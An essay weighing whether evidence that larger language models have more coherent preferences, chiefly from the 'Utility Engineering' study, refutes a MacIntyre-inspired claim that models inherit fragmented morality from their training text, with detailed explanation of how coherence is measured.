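# Do coherent preferences in larger language models refute the claim that models inherit a fragmented morality?

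## The claim that models inherit a fragmented morality, and the finding set against it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a very large body of human writing called its training corpus. Models learn from this writing to discuss duty, fairness and harm fluently, but their moral judgments are not always consistent. A model may endorse a general principle and then contradict it when judging a particular case. One explanation is that the writers of the corpus held conflicting moral outlooks, so a model that learns from all of them may inherit the conflict.

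That explanation faces an apparent counterexample. Since 2025, researchers have reported that more capable models make choices that fit a single consistent ranking better than weaker models' choices do. How much this counts against the explanation depends on the explanation's exact claim, which draws on a much older philosophical diagnosis of human moral language.

### The fragmentation thesis

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981, third edition 2007) opens with an imaginary catastrophe. The public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Rioters burn laboratories and lynch physicists, and a political movement then takes power, abolishes science teaching and imprisons or executes the remaining scientists. Later, people try to revive science. They have descriptions of experiments without the theories that gave them a point, instruments nobody remembers how to use, half-chapters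 from books and charred single pages. They assemble these into what they call physics, chemistry and biology, and almost nobody realises that the result isn't science. Adults argue over the merits of relativity and of phlogiston theory (an account of burning that chemists gave up in the eighteenth century), and children memorise the surviving parts of the periodic table.

The people in the story use words such as "neutrino" and "mass" in systematic and connected ways, and what they say and do conforms to "certain canons of consistency and coherence". But they lack the beliefs the words once depended on, so how they apply a term is partly arbitrary, even partly a matter of choice, and they keep arriving at rival premises for which nobody can give further argument.

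MacIntyre's hypothesis, the fragmentation thesis, is that moral language in the actual world is in the same condition. People still say "ought", "rights" and "justice", but the beliefs and practices that made sense of these terms have largely gone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* summarises his account of how this happened. European moral theology of the fourteenth to sixteenth centuries came to treat duties as divine commands, and so cut them off from any idea of what human beings naturally aim at. The secular philosophers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries still agreed on most of what morality required, and they tried to justify it by reason alone. MacIntyre examines their best attempts and judges that each failed. He compares the result to the Polynesian customs that European explorers encountered. The islanders could say that something was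 taboo, but could no longer explain why, or what "taboo" meant.

An obvious objection is that a disaster on this scale would have left a record. MacIntyre replies that the process was long and hard to identify, and that academic history, which is less than two centuries old, began after most of it was over. Academic historians also aim for a neutrality that rules out words like "disorder". He also thinks philosophical analysis could not detect the damage, because it describes language as it now stands. He even says that if the hypothesis looked plausible at first sight, it would have to be false. These defences make his thesis difficult to refute by observation, which matters when someone offers an observation against a claim derived from it.

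MacIntyre does point to a symptom, which is that modern moral debates have no prospect of ending. One of his three examples concerns private schools and private medicine. Some people argue from justice that every citizen should have, as far as possible, an equal opportunity to develop his or her talents. They say this requires equal access to health care and education, so the government must provide both out of taxation, nobody may buy an unfair share, and private schools and private medical practice must be abolished. Their opponents argue from freedom that everybody has a right to take on only the obligations, and make only the contracts, that he or she wishes. They conclude that physicians and teachers must be free to practise on their own terms, that patients and parents must be free to choose among them, and that the licensing rules restraining private practice must be abolished.

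MacIntyre says that both arguments are valid, or could be made valid with a little expansion. The trouble is that one starts from a claim of equality and the other from a claim of liberty. These are different kinds of claim, and modern society has no established way to weigh one against the other. He calls this conceptual incommensurability, a term he adapts from the philosophy of science. Each party can reason back from its conclusion to its premise, but can then only assert that premise. More facts about hospitals would not help much, since the two parties could agree on all of them and still disagree about private medicine.

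The premises also come from different traditions. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Moral debate per Alasdair MacIntyre* (2020), MacIntyre traces the argument from equality to Rousseau and the British philosopher T. H. Green, and the argument from freedom to Adam Smith. In his example about abortion, he sets a concept of rights with Lockean antecedents against a Kantian test of universalisability and a Thomist appeal to the moral law. Each concept once belonged to a larger body of thought. People now use the concepts without the rest, and in that sense they argue with fragments.

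People who argue in this way present their views as more than wishes. "Because it is your duty" is offered as a reason whoever says it, whereas "because I wish it" is a reason only for a hearer who has some cause to care about the speaker's wishes. On MacIntyre's account, modern moral argument keeps this impersonal form but has lost the shared standards on which it depends. The loss also affects private thought. If I have no reason that ought to move an opponent, then I had none when I made up my own mind, and my settled conviction may rest only on a decision. MacIntyre sees in this at least the appearance of a "disquieting private arbitrariness". The observation applies even to people whose views are perfectly stable, so it bears directly on how to interpret a model with stable preferences.

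### From societies to language models

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each point in the corpus. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it minimises the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens). This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document in the manner of that document. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They train it on example conversations, then have people or other models compare its answers, and adjust it towards the preferred ones.

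Pretraining and post-training treat moral conflict differently. During pretraining, a model scores well if it continues a socialist pamphlet as a socialist would and a libertarian pamphlet as a libertarian would, with no penalty if the two continuations contradict each other. Post-training favours a single recognisable character who answers all users. Disagreement may enter again at this stage, since the judges and the people who write their instructions may have conflicting moral views.

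MacIntyre's thesis is about human societies, and no published author appears to have applied it to what models learn from text. The closest attempt is *AI Alignment is missing the most obvious thing*, a draft essay by the ethicist Oleg Davydov. It is a weak source because the online forum LessWrong automatically rejected it. Davydov criticises the written rules and preference comparisons that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. He argues that moral rules make sense only within the practices that gave rise to them, so a list of rules in isolation is a list of fragments in MacIntyre's sense. As evidence, he says that every attempt to specify "harmless" runs into awkward cases that require further specification. His argument concerns post-training and doesn't address what a model learns in pretraining from the conflicting outlooks of millions of writers.

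Inherited fragmentation, the claim that a model's moral inconsistency comes from the conflicting moral outlooks in its training text, is thus a reconstruction and should not be attributed to MacIntyre. It combines three claims that may be true or false independently. The corpus claim is that the training text is morally fragmented. The disposition claim is that the model's own tendencies to respond have the same fragmentation. The output claim is that this fragmentation shows in inconsistent answers.

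The corpus claim is hard to deny in its weak form, which is that the corpus contains moral arguments whose premises share no common measure. MacIntyre finds such arguments in newspaper editorials, high-school debates, radio talk shows and letters to congressmen, and a great deal of similar writing is now online, where developers gather text. A pluralist who thinks that equality and liberty are both genuine values and will always conflict could accept the weak form and reject the whole story of decline. The strong form, that the moral language of the corpus consists of remnants, is less straightforward, because a corpus may also include Aristotle and Aquinas, from whom a model could learn a good deal about the setting that modern moral terms have lost. It could hardly learn the practices themselves from texts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a practice for MacIntyre is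 a complex social activity such as medicine or chess, and people can gain the goods internal to it only by pursuing excellence in it. Inherited fragmentation needs only the weak form of the claim to explain inconsistent answers.

The disposition claim goes further. A library also contains conflicting outlooks, but it has no tendency to give one answer over another. For a model to inherit fragmentation, the conflicts in the text must leave traces in whatever produces its answers. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looks for moral categories inside models whose internal workings are open to inspection. It takes its categories from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction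 in the model's internal activity along which text about loyalty, say, differs from other text. The cosine between two directions is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average across pairs of moral categories was 0.26, and a comparison with a matched set of non-moral concepts indicated that the overlap was specific to morality. The categories are therefore partly related, but they do not merge into one general detector of moral content.

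According to the study, the pattern of overlap reflects the statistics of the corpus. The study found no sign of the theory's division between foundations that protect individuals and foundations that bind groups, but the test was weak. There are only ten distinct ways to make the split, so even a perfect match could not have reached the usual 5 per cent significance level. The researchers also found that the direction for a moral dilemma was partly a combination of the directions for the two values in conflict. Those two directions accounted for 2.7 times as much of it as a mismatched pair did, though most of its variance was specific to the conflict. They conclude that a model represents the tension between values, not a judgment that has already resolved it.

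This lends the disposition claim some support, since it suggests that regularities in the text shape the model and that conflicts between values survive training in some form. But it falls well short of establishing the claim, because a model may represent a conflict without switching sides from one answer to the next. Similarly, a person with a firm opinion on private medicine can still see that equality and liberty conflict.

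There is more direct evidence for the output claim, most of it rather old. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews it. Nunes and colleagues (2024) described "moral hypocrisy" in models, meaning gaps between the abstract principles a model endorses and its judgments of concrete cases. Simmons (2022) described "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. Other results in the review suggest a more ordered morality. Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), for example, found that larger models match human moral and political values more closely.

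All of this work concerns models much weaker than current ones, and it does not identify the cause of the inconsistency. Mimicry could come from the corpus, where people of different politics justify themselves differently. It could also come from post-training, if judges prefer answers that agree with them. A gap between a model's stated principles and its verdicts may only mean that it applies principles badly, as people often do. Even a complete list of inconsistent answers would therefore not establish whether moral conflicts in the corpus had produced them.

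### The argument from coherence

The finding about larger models seems to offer a shortcut through these difficulties. If inherited fragmentation produces inconsistency, and the most capable models are increasingly consistent, then perhaps they have not inherited it. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model that had inherited a fragmented morality would have incoherent preferences.
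2. Larger models have more coherent preferences.
3. The preferences that researchers elicit from a model are good evidence of its moral outlook.

Therefore, larger models have not inherited a fragmented morality.

A "preference" in this argument is a regular tendency to choose one outcome over another, and doesn't imply feelings. Preferences are coherent to the degree that they are complete and transitive, and so fit one ranking. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or values both equally. They are transitive if a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

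The dispute about schools shows why premise 1 is attractive. Take three possible systems: one in which the state has abolished private schools, a mixed one, and one in which all schools are private. Someone who cares only about equality might rank them in that order, and someone who cares only about freedom of contract might reverse it. Each ranking is coherent. Suppose that a model has absorbed both outlooks and that the wording of a question determines which one it applies. It may apply equality to the first two comparisons, preferring abolition to the mixed system and the mixed system to the private one. If it then applies freedom of contract when comparing the private system with abolition, it prefers the private system, and its preferences form a cycle. One would expect many such cycles in a model that had absorbed many incompatible outlooks and had no way to decide among them.

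Premise 3 connects the choices to morality. A model can write an essay defending almost any moral position, so its essays are poor evidence of its own position. A defender of the argument may say that choices are better evidence, because a model could hardly stay consistent across thousands of comparisons by imitating different authors at different times.

The argument has a gap because premise 2 is comparative and the conclusion is absolute. A model may have more coherent preferences than its predecessor and still have rather incoherent ones. The natural fix is to state the whole argument in terms of degree: the more fragmentation a model has inherited, the less coherent its preferences will be; larger models have more coherent preferences; so they have inherited less fragmentation. This version claims less and better fits the evidence, which is a trend across models.

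If the argument is sound, it would refute the disposition claim for larger models, along with the claim's explanation of any inconsistency that remains in their answers. It would also cast doubt on that explanation for smaller models. If a larger model can learn from much the same text and end up with consistent preferences, the text alone cannot explain a smaller model's inconsistency, and lack of ability becomes the more likely cause.

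None of this would refute the corpus claim. The argument is about what a model does with its sources, and its conclusion could be true however badly those sources conflict. Someone could read every editorial on private medicine and form a settled opinion without bringing the editorials into agreement or finding the common measure that MacIntyre says is missing. The argument bears even less on the fragmentation thesis itself, which is about the society that produced the text.

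### Arbitrary unification

The finding does not refute the corpus claim, so it can also be interpreted very differently. On this rival reading, called arbitrary unification, training combines conflicting sources into a single ranking that nothing in them justifies. Larger models would then be more consistent because they impose such a ranking more thoroughly than smaller models can.

Suppose a model always ranks an expansion of public health care above the freedom of physicians to set their own terms, and trades one against the other at a steady rate across hundreds of questions. Its preferences are coherent, but the rate may depend on how many pages in the corpus favour each side, or on the tastes of the people who compared answers during post-training. Neither would be a reason to think the rate correct, and a different corpus or group of judges might have produced a different but equally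 consistent rate. MacIntyre's remark about private arbitrariness describes the human counterpart, a person who has made up their mind but could not say what made the other answer worse.

Davydov makes a related complaint that the people who develop these systems are mostly Western, secular and English-speaking, and that the models carry this community's idea of the good to everyone else under the name of human values. His complaint differs from the one about arbitrary unification in assuming that the ranking belongs to an actual moral community, whereas a ranking that emerged from the proportions of a corpus might belong to nobody.

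A defender of the argument from coherence can answer that unification need not be arbitrary. People sometimes reconcile rival outlooks for good reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacIntyre allows for rational progress of this kind, in which a new theory explains both why its predecessor looked promising and why it failed. A large model might have found some such reconciliation in its sources. Both sides can therefore accept that larger models have more coherent preferences, and even that these preferences are good evidence of a moral outlook. They disagree about premise 1, which concerns whether a model could inherit a fragmented morality and still rank everything consistently. A further rise in consistency would fit either view. Choosing between them would require knowing why the model ranks one value above another, and whether anything in its sources supports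 that ranking.

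## What preference coherence means and how it is measured

The argument from coherence and the rival reading, arbitrary unification, are two interpretations of the same measurements. Those measurements rely on a definition of coherence from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. The definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word, and preferences that meet it perfectly can still be absurd.

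### Preferences and utility functions

A preference relation describes which of two outcomes someone prefers. x ≻ y means that they prefer x to y, and x ∼ y means that they are indifferent, valuing both exactly equally. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the main study of coherence in language models, defines coherence as completeness plus transitivity.

In this notation, completeness means that for every pair, x ≻ y, y ≻ x or x ∼ y. Transitivity means that if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z. A person's preferences are incomplete if there is even one pair, such as a career in music and a career in law, that they can neither rank nor regard as exactly equal.

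For preferences to form a ranking, transitivity must also cover indifference. Someone who can't taste the difference between 7 and 8 grams of sugar in their coffee, or between 8 and 9, may be indifferent within each pair but still prefer 9 grams to 7. With only one strict preference, they can't violate transitivity of strict preference, but their preferences still don't fit a ranking, because 7 and 9 would both have to be level with 8. The usual remedy is to apply transitivity to the relation "at least as good as", which includes both preference and indifference.

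A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. If there are finitely many outcomes, complete and transitive preferences always have such a function. One such function sets U(x) to the number of outcomes that x beats. If x ≻ y, then x beats y and, by transitivity, everything that y beats, so U(x) exceeds U(y) by at least 1. If x ∼ y, the two beat the same outcomes, so U(x) = U(y). Completeness rules out any other case.

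For the person who cares only about equality, we can set each school system's utility by counting how many of the other systems they rank below it. This gives 2 for abolishing private schools, 1 for a mixed system and 0 for an all-private system. No such utilities can represent a preference cycle. If this person also preferred the all-private system to abolition, the utility of abolition would have to be greater than itself.

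The numbers express only the order. Replacing 2, 1 and 0 with 1,000, 3 and −50, or with any other numbers in the same order, would give an equally good utility function. The large gap between 1,000 and 3 would not mean that abolition was much better than the mixed system. Having a utility function in this sense means having a complete and transitive ranking. As Mazeika and colleagues point out, it does not imply accepting utilitarianism, the moral theory that judges actions by the total well-being they produce.

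### From repeated answers to probabilities

These definitions assume that a preference is fixed, but a language model can give different answers to the same question. The software that runs it normally draws each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. If the model assigns "A" a probability of 0.8 and "B" 0.2, it will answer "A" about four times in five.

Mazeika and colleagues therefore put each question to a model many times. They present two outcomes, x and y, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", as options A and B. They ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allow only "A" or "B" as the answer. They collect ten answers with the outcomes in one order and ten in the reverse order. The share of the 20 answers that favour x is their estimate of P(x over y), the probability that the model chooses x. Because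 the order is reversed, a model that always answers "A" gets an estimate of 50 per cent, as an indifferent model would, although always answering "A" is not obviously the same as being indifferent.

Twenty answers give a rough estimate. If the true probability of choosing x is 55 per cent, fewer than half of the answers will favour x in about a quarter of batches of 20, and the preference will appear reversed. Some apparent cycles may therefore be sampling errors. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that 20 answers give limited resolution, but report that collecting more made little difference to the resulting utilities.

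They connect the probabilities to a ranking with a statistical model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In 1927, Thurstone proposed several versions, which differ in their assumptions about how the values of the options vary together. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) uses the name "Thurstonian" for the whole family. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, independently of the utilities of all other outcomes. It follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). On each occasion, the language model chooses the outcome with the higher utility.

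The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal. Here its mean is μ(x) − μ(y) and its variance is σ²(x) + σ²(y). The language model chooses x whenever this difference is above zero, and so

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below t.

Suppose that μ(x) = 1, μ(y) = 0 and both variances are 0.5. The fraction is then 1/√1 = 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the language model chooses x over y 84 per cent of the time. If a third outcome z has mean −1 and the same variance, the model chooses y over z 84 per cent of the time and x over z about 98 per cent of the time, since Φ(2) is about 0.98. If the variances of x and y rise from 0.5 to 2, the fraction for x and y falls to 1/√4 = 0.5, and the model chooses x over y 69 per cent of the time.

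The gaps between the means are therefore more informative than the gaps between ordinary utilities. The size of a gap relative to the variances determines how reliably the language model chooses one outcome over another. But a large gap in this sense doesn't imply that the model values the chosen outcome much more highly. Nearly everyone would choose $11 over $10 every time, although the difference in value is tiny.

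In this Thurstonian model, x beats y more than half the time exactly when μ(x) is greater than μ(y). The means therefore form a single ranking, and the model cannot produce a cycle in which each outcome beats the next more often than not, whatever the variances. It cannot fit a language model's choices well if they contain many such cycles, which is why Mazeika and colleagues treat a good fit as evidence of coherence.

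Mazeika and colleagues fit the means and variances by adjusting them until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed shares. Their list of 500 outcomes requires 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. Of the 124,750 possible pairs, they use 8,965 for the fit. Their software starts with random pairs, then mostly selects pairs whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons.

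### Three measures and their chance levels

Decisiveness is how far, on average, the choice probabilities for a pair depart from 50–50. Mazeika and colleagues call it average confidence. They take the larger of the two shares for each pair, so 90–10 and 10–90 both count as 90 per cent, and average it over all the pairs. The scale runs from 50 to 100 per cent. A model that answered by flipping a coin 20 times for each pair would score more than 50, because 20 flips split evenly less than one time in five. The larger share would average 58.8 per cent, and Mazeika and colleagues obtained 58.7 per cent for a coin-flipping model.

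Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a loose proxy for completeness. Someone who values all outcomes equally has complete preferences but the lowest possible decisiveness. Conversely, a forced choice gives a model no way to show that it cannot compare two outcomes, so a model that settled every such pair by some fixed rule would look fully decisive. The score also depends on the list of outcomes, since easy comparisons such as $10 against $500,000 would raise it for almost any model. They caution that decisive choices could still be "merely random arrangements", which is why they also test for cycles.

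Cycle probability is the chance that three randomly drawn outcomes form a preference cycle. Three outcomes make three pairs, and each pair can go either way, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Six of these rank the outcomes from first to last. The other two are cycles, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, or the reverse. If every choice were a coin flip, the eight patterns would be equally likely, so the chance level is two in eight, or 25 per cent.

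Mazeika and colleagues report a higher cycle probability for the coin-flipping model than the theoretical 25 per cent. They give its logarithm as −0.484, which corresponds to a probability of about 33 per cent if the logarithm is to base 10, as on the axis of their chart. Because they don't explain the calculation, it is safest to compare their other cycle figures with this published baseline.

If no pair is tied, only cycles of three need checking. Suppose w beats x, x beats y, y beats z and z beats w. If y beats w, then w, x and y form a cycle of three. If w beats y, then w, y and z form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle, so choices with no cycles of three have no cycles at all and form a ranking. With ten outcomes, choices made by coin flip would form a ranking only about once in ten million attempts.

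Utility-model accuracy is the share of held-out choices that the fitted utilities predict correctly. The researchers set some pairs of outcomes aside, fit the means and variances to the others, and predict that the language model will choose the outcome with the higher mean in each held-out pair. The prediction is correct if the language model chose that outcome in most of its answers. Chance is 50 per cent, and the coin-flipping model scored 50.3 per cent.

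The test must use held-out pairs because a statistical model with 1,000 adjustable numbers could fit a lot of noise in the pairs used to fit it. It can predict an unseen choice between x and z only if other comparisons, such as x with y and y with z, contain information about that choice. However, even a language model with a perfect underlying ranking may score below 100 per cent. If the language model is nearly indifferent between two outcomes, its majority answer is partly luck, and a wrong prediction for that pair counts as much as one for a pair where its answers were unanimous.

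### Strong stochastic transitivity

Cycle probability and utility-model accuracy take into account only which item wins each pair, not the size of the majority. The sizes can provide more evidence about whether one ranking lies behind the choices. Suppose every item has a single fixed score, and random noise moves this score up or down each time a choice is made. Suppose also that the noise is independent and identically distributed, meaning that knowing the noise for one item doesn't help predict the noise for another, and that the noise follows the same distribution for all items.

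The probability of choosing x over y then depends only on the gap between their scores, and a larger gap never lowers it. If x scores at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, the gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps and so at least as large as either. It follows that the choice probabilities must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity:

if P(x over y) ≥ ½ and P(y over z) ≥ ½, then P(x over z) ≥ max{P(x over y), P(y over z)}.

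*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, also explains the condition through distances on a one-dimensional scale. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires only that P(x over z) be at least the smaller of the two rates, and weak stochastic transitivity that it be at least one half. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that the strong condition implies the moderate one, which in turn implies the weak one.

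| x over y | y over z | x over z | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 75% | holds | holds | holds |
| 84% | 60% | 69% | fails | holds | holds |
| 70% | 80% | 60% | fails | fails | holds |
| 56% | 56% | 44% | fails | fails | fails |

The case of 70, 80 and 60 per cent contains no cycle, and the ranking x, y, z predicts every winner, so neither cycle probability nor utility-model accuracy would show a problem. But if the three items had fixed scores with identical noise, x would beat z at least as often as y does, which is 80 per cent of the time. Instead, x beats z only 60 per cent of the time, a shortfall of 20 points. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) averages such shortfalls over many sets of three items to test whether one ordering can explain a language model's choices.

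They also write that Thurstonian models in general satisfy the strong condition. This is true if all the variances are equal, but the version that Mazeika and colleagues fit gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate the condition. The case of 84, 60 and 69 per cent, for example, arises if x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. The utility of z varies so widely that even x, which has the highest mean, beats it only 69 per cent of the time.

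Thurstonian models with unequal variances must still satisfy moderate transitivity. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2024) studies a broad class of models in which choice probabilities depend on the difference in utility divided by a kind of distance between the options. The class includes these Thurstonian models, with the square root in the formula as the distance. The paper proves that moderate transitivity is the only testable implication of belonging to the class. The case of 70, 80 and 60 per cent therefore rules out every version of the model that Mazeika and colleagues use. The case of 84, 60 and 69 rules out only identical noise, so a violation of the strong condition alone doesn't prove that there is more than one ranking.

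Even the weak condition can fail if the noise is independent but has a different shape for each item. Three dice with each number on two faces provide an example: x has 2, 4 and 9, y has 1, 6 and 8, and z has 3, 5 and 7. Die x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each with a probability of 5/9, which gives the last row of the table. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) also uses dice as a contrast to models with identical noise. The Thurstonian model excludes cycles of this kind because it assumes normal distributions.

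### A random ranking with perfect scores

Suppose we draw four outcomes at random from the list of Mazeika and colleagues, in this order: an asteroid devastates the Earth, you receive a kayak, you become a fry cook at McDonald's, and global poverty falls by 10 per cent. We then write a program that, given any two of these outcomes, always chooses the one drawn earlier.

If someone gives this program each of the six pairs 20 times, it chooses the same outcome from that pair every time, so its decisiveness is 100 per cent. None of the four possible sets of three outcomes forms a cycle, so its cycle probability is zero. To test utility-model accuracy, we can fit the utilities without the choice between the asteroid and the job as a fry cook. The program prefers the asteroid to the kayak and the kayak to the job, so the fitted utilities place the asteroid above the job. This correctly predicts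 the held-out choice, so accuracy on this test is 100 per cent.

The prediction works for any pair except immediate neighbours in the ranking, because no other comparison reveals their order. In a list of 500 outcomes, neighbours make up only 0.4 per cent of all pairs, so with enough comparisons such a program would score close to 100 per cent. The program also satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, because it chooses the higher-ranked outcome every time.

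Four outcomes have 24 possible rankings, and all of them would get the same scores, including the reverse of this one. A program that always chose whichever description came first alphabetically would also get these scores, even though it ignored what the descriptions meant. The three measures test only whether choices are consistent, so they can't show whether the ranking is reasonable or even has anything to do with values.

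The comparison with a coin-flipping model doesn't change this, because that model makes a new random choice for every answer, while the program with the slips makes a single random draw and applies the result consistently. High scores are good evidence that a language model is not flipping coins, but they are no evidence against an arbitrary but fixed ranking, which is the kind that arbitrary unification attributes to larger models.

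## The evidence that coherence rises with scale

Premise 2 of the argument from coherence, that larger models have more coherent preferences, rests mainly on one study, *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues released it in February 2025 and presented a revised version later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Other researchers have since tested related claims using investment choices and moral dilemmas.

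### The outcomes, the models and the pairs

Mazeika and colleagues published 20 of their 500 outcomes as examples. Seven of the 20 are things that "you" receive, ranging from $10 to a furnished apartment in New York City. Three are tasks, such as spending an hour on an essay about Hume, and two are jobs. The remaining eight are events in the wider world, including a US government shutdown, a national carbon tax and the discovery of a new species in the Amazon rainforest.

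Mazeika and colleagues ask the model which state of the world it would prefer, but don't specify what the world is otherwise like. A model that already assumes doctors can cure cancer may place little value on learning that cancer has been cured. The researchers acknowledge this problem, but report that it causes little distortion in practice. Differing assumptions mainly make it harder to compare one model's utilities with another's. A single model can still be coherent if it keeps the same assumptions from one question to the next.

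The study covers 5 proprietary models and 18 open ones, whose parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. The proprietary models are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Grok 2 from xAI. An appendix lists 28 open models, without specifying which 18 were used in the coherence tests. The 28 range from a version of Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

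The software mostly selected pairs of outcomes with similar fitted means, because comparing outcomes with very different means provides little information. On average, it paired each outcome with about 36 of the other 499.

The held-out pairs used to measure utility-model accuracy were a random sample, so they included many easier comparisons, such as a kayak against an asteroid impact. A high score is therefore better evidence about the broad order of the outcomes than about the order of outcomes with similar utilities.

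### Results for the three measures

Mazeika and colleagues compare each measure with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. The table gives the correlations and the results for GPT-4o and for a model that answers by coin flip. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line.

| Measure | Coin flips | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU |
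|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
| Utility-model accuracy | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |
| Cycle probability | about 33% | about 2.5% | −0.79 (for its logarithm) |

All three measures improve with capability, and GPT-4o is far from chance on each. The correlation of 0.76 means that differences in MMLU score account for a little over half of the variation in accuracy. Treating the 23 models as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 0.9 for this correlation, but the real uncertainty is larger because models in the same family share much of their training. Even so, the direction of the trend is fairly secure for these models.

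The NeurIPS version reports GPT-4o's cycle probability only as a logarithm, −1.61. In base 10, this is about 2.5 per cent. With natural logarithms it would be 20 per cent, but the coin-flip figure would then be 62 per cent, far above the theoretical 25 per cent.

The NeurIPS version cites an appendix for the counting rule, but that appendix lists the study's limitations. The coin-flip figure is too high even in base 10, so the ratio between the two figures is probably more reliable than either figure alone. By that ratio, GPT-4o produced cycles about one-thirteenth as often as coin flips did.

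Mazeika and colleagues also write that the cycle probability falls below 1 per cent in the largest models. GPT-4o's rate is higher, although it has the highest MMLU score of the 21 models that they rank by capability in another chart. The claim may be true of other models in the study, but a cautious summary is that cycles are rare in the most capable models and make up a few per cent of triples at most. GPT-4o's preferences are close to a single ranking, but even a few per cent is a large number of cycles. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, and if GPT-4o's rate held for all of them, its choices would contain roughly half a million cycles.

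The three measures also depend on one another. Suppose a model has a consistent ranking of three outcomes but follows it only weakly, choosing the better outcome 55 per cent of the time in every pair. If we take the majority of 20 answers for each pair and break ties by coin flip, the majorities form a cycle 22 per cent of the time, almost as often as with random choices. If the model chooses the better outcome 75 per cent of the time, they form a cycle less than 1 per cent of the time, although the ranking is the same. Greater decisiveness may therefore explain some of the fall in cycles. A weaker model with many apparent cycles might have a consistent ranking that it follows only weakly, in which case its cycles would not be evidence of conflicting outlooks.

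### Reading utilities from internal activity

A ranking that fits a model's choices may be only a convenient summary of them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore looked for traces of the utilities inside the open models. They gave a model one outcome at a time and recorded its internal activity at each layer (one of the successive stages of its computation). They trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of the outcome's utility from this activity. The probes never received two outcomes together, so they could succeed only if the activity for a single outcome contained information about its place in the ranking.

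Predictions from the best layer were close to chance for the smallest model in this comparison, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They were more accurate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and more accurate still for the 70-billion-parameter one, where they approached the accuracy of the utilities fitted directly to the choices. In a second comparison of four Llama and Qwen models, the error fell from the earlier layers to the later ones and was lower in the two larger models.

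This is some evidence that larger models form an evaluation of an outcome before comparing it with anything else. It is not fully independent of the choice data, because the probes learn from the same choices. If a small model's choices hardly fit a ranking, a probe has little to find. Mazeika and colleagues also don't specify whether the test pairs contained outcomes new to the probe. This matters because the activity at one layer of a large model consists of thousands of numbers, and a linear function of that many numbers can assign almost any utilities to 500 familiar outcomes. Finally, a successful probe shows that the information is present but doesn't establish that the model uses it to choose.

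### Capability, chat models and moral content

The study describes its finding as coherence emerging with scale, but the horizontal axis of its charts is the MMLU score, a measure of capability that often doesn't track model size. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scores lower than Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion, presumably because Llama 2's training was older and less effective. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had not disclosed the sizes of their models. The study's list of models includes seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, which would allow a cleaner test of size within one family, but Mazeika and colleagues report correlations only for all the models together.

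The argument from coherence would be much the same if it were restated in terms of more capable models. But a more capable model also understands the questions better. A weak model may choose inconsistently only because it does not know what a popular domain name is worth or what follows when the Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2 per cent. Coherence could therefore rise with capability even if moral conflicts in the corpus had never caused any of the inconsistency. A defender of the argument would welcome this explanation of the weaker models' inconsistency, but it implies that the trend measures growing knowledge, which would look the same whether or not the models had inherited conflicting outlooks.

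All the models on the list are chat models, which have gone through post-training. Post-training favours one recognisable character, so it is an obvious possible source of a single ranking. More capable models may also have had more thorough post-training. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers would need to measure the same model before and after it. Without that comparison, the trend can't show what a model takes from its corpus.

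The list of outcomes is perhaps the greatest difficulty. Of the 20 published examples, a handful would come up in a moral argument, and none is a dilemma. Choosing between a horse and a kayak would not reveal whether a model had inherited a conflict between equality and liberty.

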